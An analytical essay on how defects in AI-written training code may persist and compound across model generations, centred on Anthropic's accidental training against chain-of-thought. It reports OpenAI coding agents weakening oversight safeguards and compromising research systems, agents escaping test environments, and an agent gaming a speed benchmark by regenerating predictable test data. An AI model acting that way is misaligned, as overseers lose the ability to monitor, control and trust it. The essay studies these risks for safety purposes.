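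The safety research group Redwood Research examines the case in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, so the error was at least two months old when the company disclosed it. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that after finding this separate error, Anthropic should have changed its process so that it could not happen again.

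The larger error would have been easy to catch. If 8% of episodes are affected and an auditor checks 100 at random, the chance of missing the error is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. If the smaller error affects 0.01% of samples, a check of 100 would find it only 1% of the time, and the auditor would need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. Redwood Research suggests an automatic test that would avoid this manual checking. The test would change the reasoning, leave the rest of the episode alone, and see whether the reward changes. Redwood guesses that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

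The harm so far is probably modest. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe. Redwood also doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude's reasoning reveals less than that of OpenAI's models. It does not attribute the faulty code to AI, so the case is evidence of how long such a defect can last, but not of how often AI introduces one.

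The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several more cases from Anthropic's August report, including further exposure of models' reasoning to grading, training on misaligned behavior during a production run, and a group of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. At OpenAI, AI agents themselves caused the damage. According to EconoTimes, the company's 20 October incident report described two internal coding agents that had weakened the safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI.

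### Can defects build up from one model to the next?

The worry that they can rests on five premises:

1. AI does a growing share of the work of building AI.
2. Some of the code it writes has defects that get past review and tests.
3. Some of these defects are still hidden when the company trains its next model.
4. The next model inherits them, either because the company reuses the code or because the defect changed what an earlier model learned and passed on.
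5. A model with inherited flaws introduces more defects, or misses more, so each generation starts out worse than the last.

The companies' own figures support the claim that AI is doing a growing share of the work, and field studies of AI-written code leave little doubt that some defects get through. The case of the exposed reasoning shows that a defect can persist from one model to the next, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Correcting the code may not undo the effect. According to Redwood Research, if a company starts training a new model on reasoning written by an affected one, the new model could partly inherit the tendency to obscure its reasoning.

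The last premise has the least evidence. It isn't obvious how most defects in a training program would make a model worse at writing code, and so far each generation of models has written better code than the one before. Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

Anthropic has warned of a related danger in a future where AI builds its successors without people. Rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", according to the warning quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Misalignment is not the same as a bug, but a bug in a reward or a test is one way it could arise and escape notice.

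### Faster generations inherit more

Suppose people and AI reviewers find 10% of the remaining hidden defects each month. If a company starts training a new model every six months, 53% of the defects hidden at one start are still hidden at the next. If it starts one every two months, 81% are. (If discovery runs continuously at that rate instead of in monthly steps, the shares are 55% and 82%.)

| Time between models | Share of hidden defects that reach the next model | Later models that the average defect reaches |
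|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 28% | 0.4 |
| 6 months | 53% | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 73% | 2.7 |
| 2 months | 81% | 4.3 |

The last column is the sum of a defect's chances of reaching each later model. With two months between models, 81% of defects reach the next model, 66% reach the one after that, and so on.

When developers train models more often, each hidden defect affects more models before anyone finds it, and developers have less time to notice the harm in one model before they use it to help build another. The number of hidden defects at any given time stays the same if developers add and find defects at the same monthly rates as before.

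Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Faster improvement also doesn't necessarily mean more frequent new models, since each one could be a bigger improvement on the last.

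If the search for defects speeds up just as much, the share inherited hardly changes. To keep it at 53% with a new model every two months, reviewers and users would have to find 27% of the hidden defects each month instead of 10%. AI can probably reach that rate for flaws visible in the code, but it is much less likely to do so for problems that appear only after months of use.

Slowing down would lower the share of hidden defects that each new model inherits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. In the example, stretching the gap between models from two months to four would lower the inherited share from 81% to 66%, as long as people kept searching. Short pauses achieve less. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks this summer, after its agents had compromised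 its research systems. At the example's rate of 10% a month, people would find about 5% of the hidden defects in two weeks. But the company spent the time testing and strengthening its security, so it may have found a larger share of the flaws in that area.

Inheritance alone doesn't make the number of hidden defects grow forever. Let s be the share of hidden defects that survive until the next model, and k the average number of extra hidden defects that each one causes in the meantime. Then

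hidden in the next model = (s + k) × hidden in this model + new defects.

The number levels off if s + k is less than 1. Suppose the work on each model adds 100 hidden defects of its own. The number hidden eventually settles at these levels:

| Extra defects caused by every ten hidden ones | A new model every six months | A new model every two months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 213 | 526 |
| 1 | 271 | 1,111 |
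| 2 | 372 | Grows without limit |

Nobody has measured k. It is close to zero for a setting that crashes training jobs, but a defect that disables an important test could let through every later defect that the test would have caught. k also may not stay constant. A stronger model may introduce fewer new defects and find more of the old ones, which would lower all the numbers in the table.

### What might keep the number down

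AI both writes and reviews code. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change. Looking back, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat site, before they reached users.

A review that catches a third of the defects is useful, but it only offsets a 50% increase in code, and Anthropic's engineers are merging many times as much code as before. The test may also overstate Claude's ability to find defects. People wrote the code it reviewed, and Claude would probably miss more of the mistakes in code it wrote itself. Every bug in the test had also caused an incident, so the sample contains none that are still hidden.

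Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that extra AI reviewers cannot remove the risk of hidden defects if they all work from the same incomplete documents. For example, if the instructions for a training program omit the requirement that the reward ignore the model's reasoning, ten reviewers can check the code against those instructions and find nothing wrong.

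Many errors lower a model's performance, which is reassuring because AI companies watch performance closely. OpenAI's agents do best at monitoring training runs for problems, succeeding 79% of the time. Such monitoring should catch most crashes and many of the larger drops in quality. Small errors are harder to catch because a model in training can learn to do well despite them, as Redwood Research notes, while its behavior suffers in ways the scores don't show.

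Some errors in AI-written code raise the score used to judge it, so in AI research they would look like progress. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a program for storing data. The agent made the program six times as fast, and the new version passed every test of correctness. But the test data were predictable, and the program was recreating them on request instead of storing them.

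Researchers are especially likely to keep defects that inflate test scores. Suppose they try 1,000 changes to a training method, of which 20 are real improvements and 10 contain such a defect. If they adopt every change that scores better, a third of what they adopt is worthless or harmful, although only 1% of the changes they tried had the defect. Agents let researchers try many more changes, so the number of false improvements will rise unless someone checks the higher-scoring changes with a separate test.

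Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of defects. Engineers have proved that some real systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4, behave as their specifications require in every situation the proof covers. Krentsel and colleagues stress that even with such a proof, the requirements may not express what people want, and the assumptions about the environment may not match the real world.

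Engineers could try to prove that the program that calculates the reward never reads the part of the record holding the model's reasoning. Such a proof would have prevented the error behind the 8%, but it would not have helped with an older model, Claude Opus 4. Redwood Research believes that model's reasoning was exposed because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this, so nobody would have known to state the requirement. Redwood Research also notes that Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer itself, which the reward has to take into account. In those cases, training would put pressure on the model's reasoning even though the proof held.

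All these checks, and the estimates built on them, assume that defects are accidental, so they could fail completely against a flaw that a person or an AI system hid on purpose.

### What companies have to report

Two US states have passed laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours.

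Companies can only report failures that have surfaced. If a defect enters a training program in January and causes a serious incident in November, the reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. The law shortens the time between discovery and report, but not the ten months between the defect and the incident.

Even a known defect may fall outside California's definition. That definition covers deaths or injuries that result from tampering with a model or losing control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An error that exposes a model's reasoning to the reward, but has not yet hurt anyone, would probably not qualify.

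The number of reported incidents is also a poor guide to the number of hidden defects. In November, according to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. Whether 80 is many depends on how many agents the company ran, for how long, and how carefully it looked for escapes. Incident reports would be much more useful to forecasters if they included these details and how long the underlying defect went undetected.
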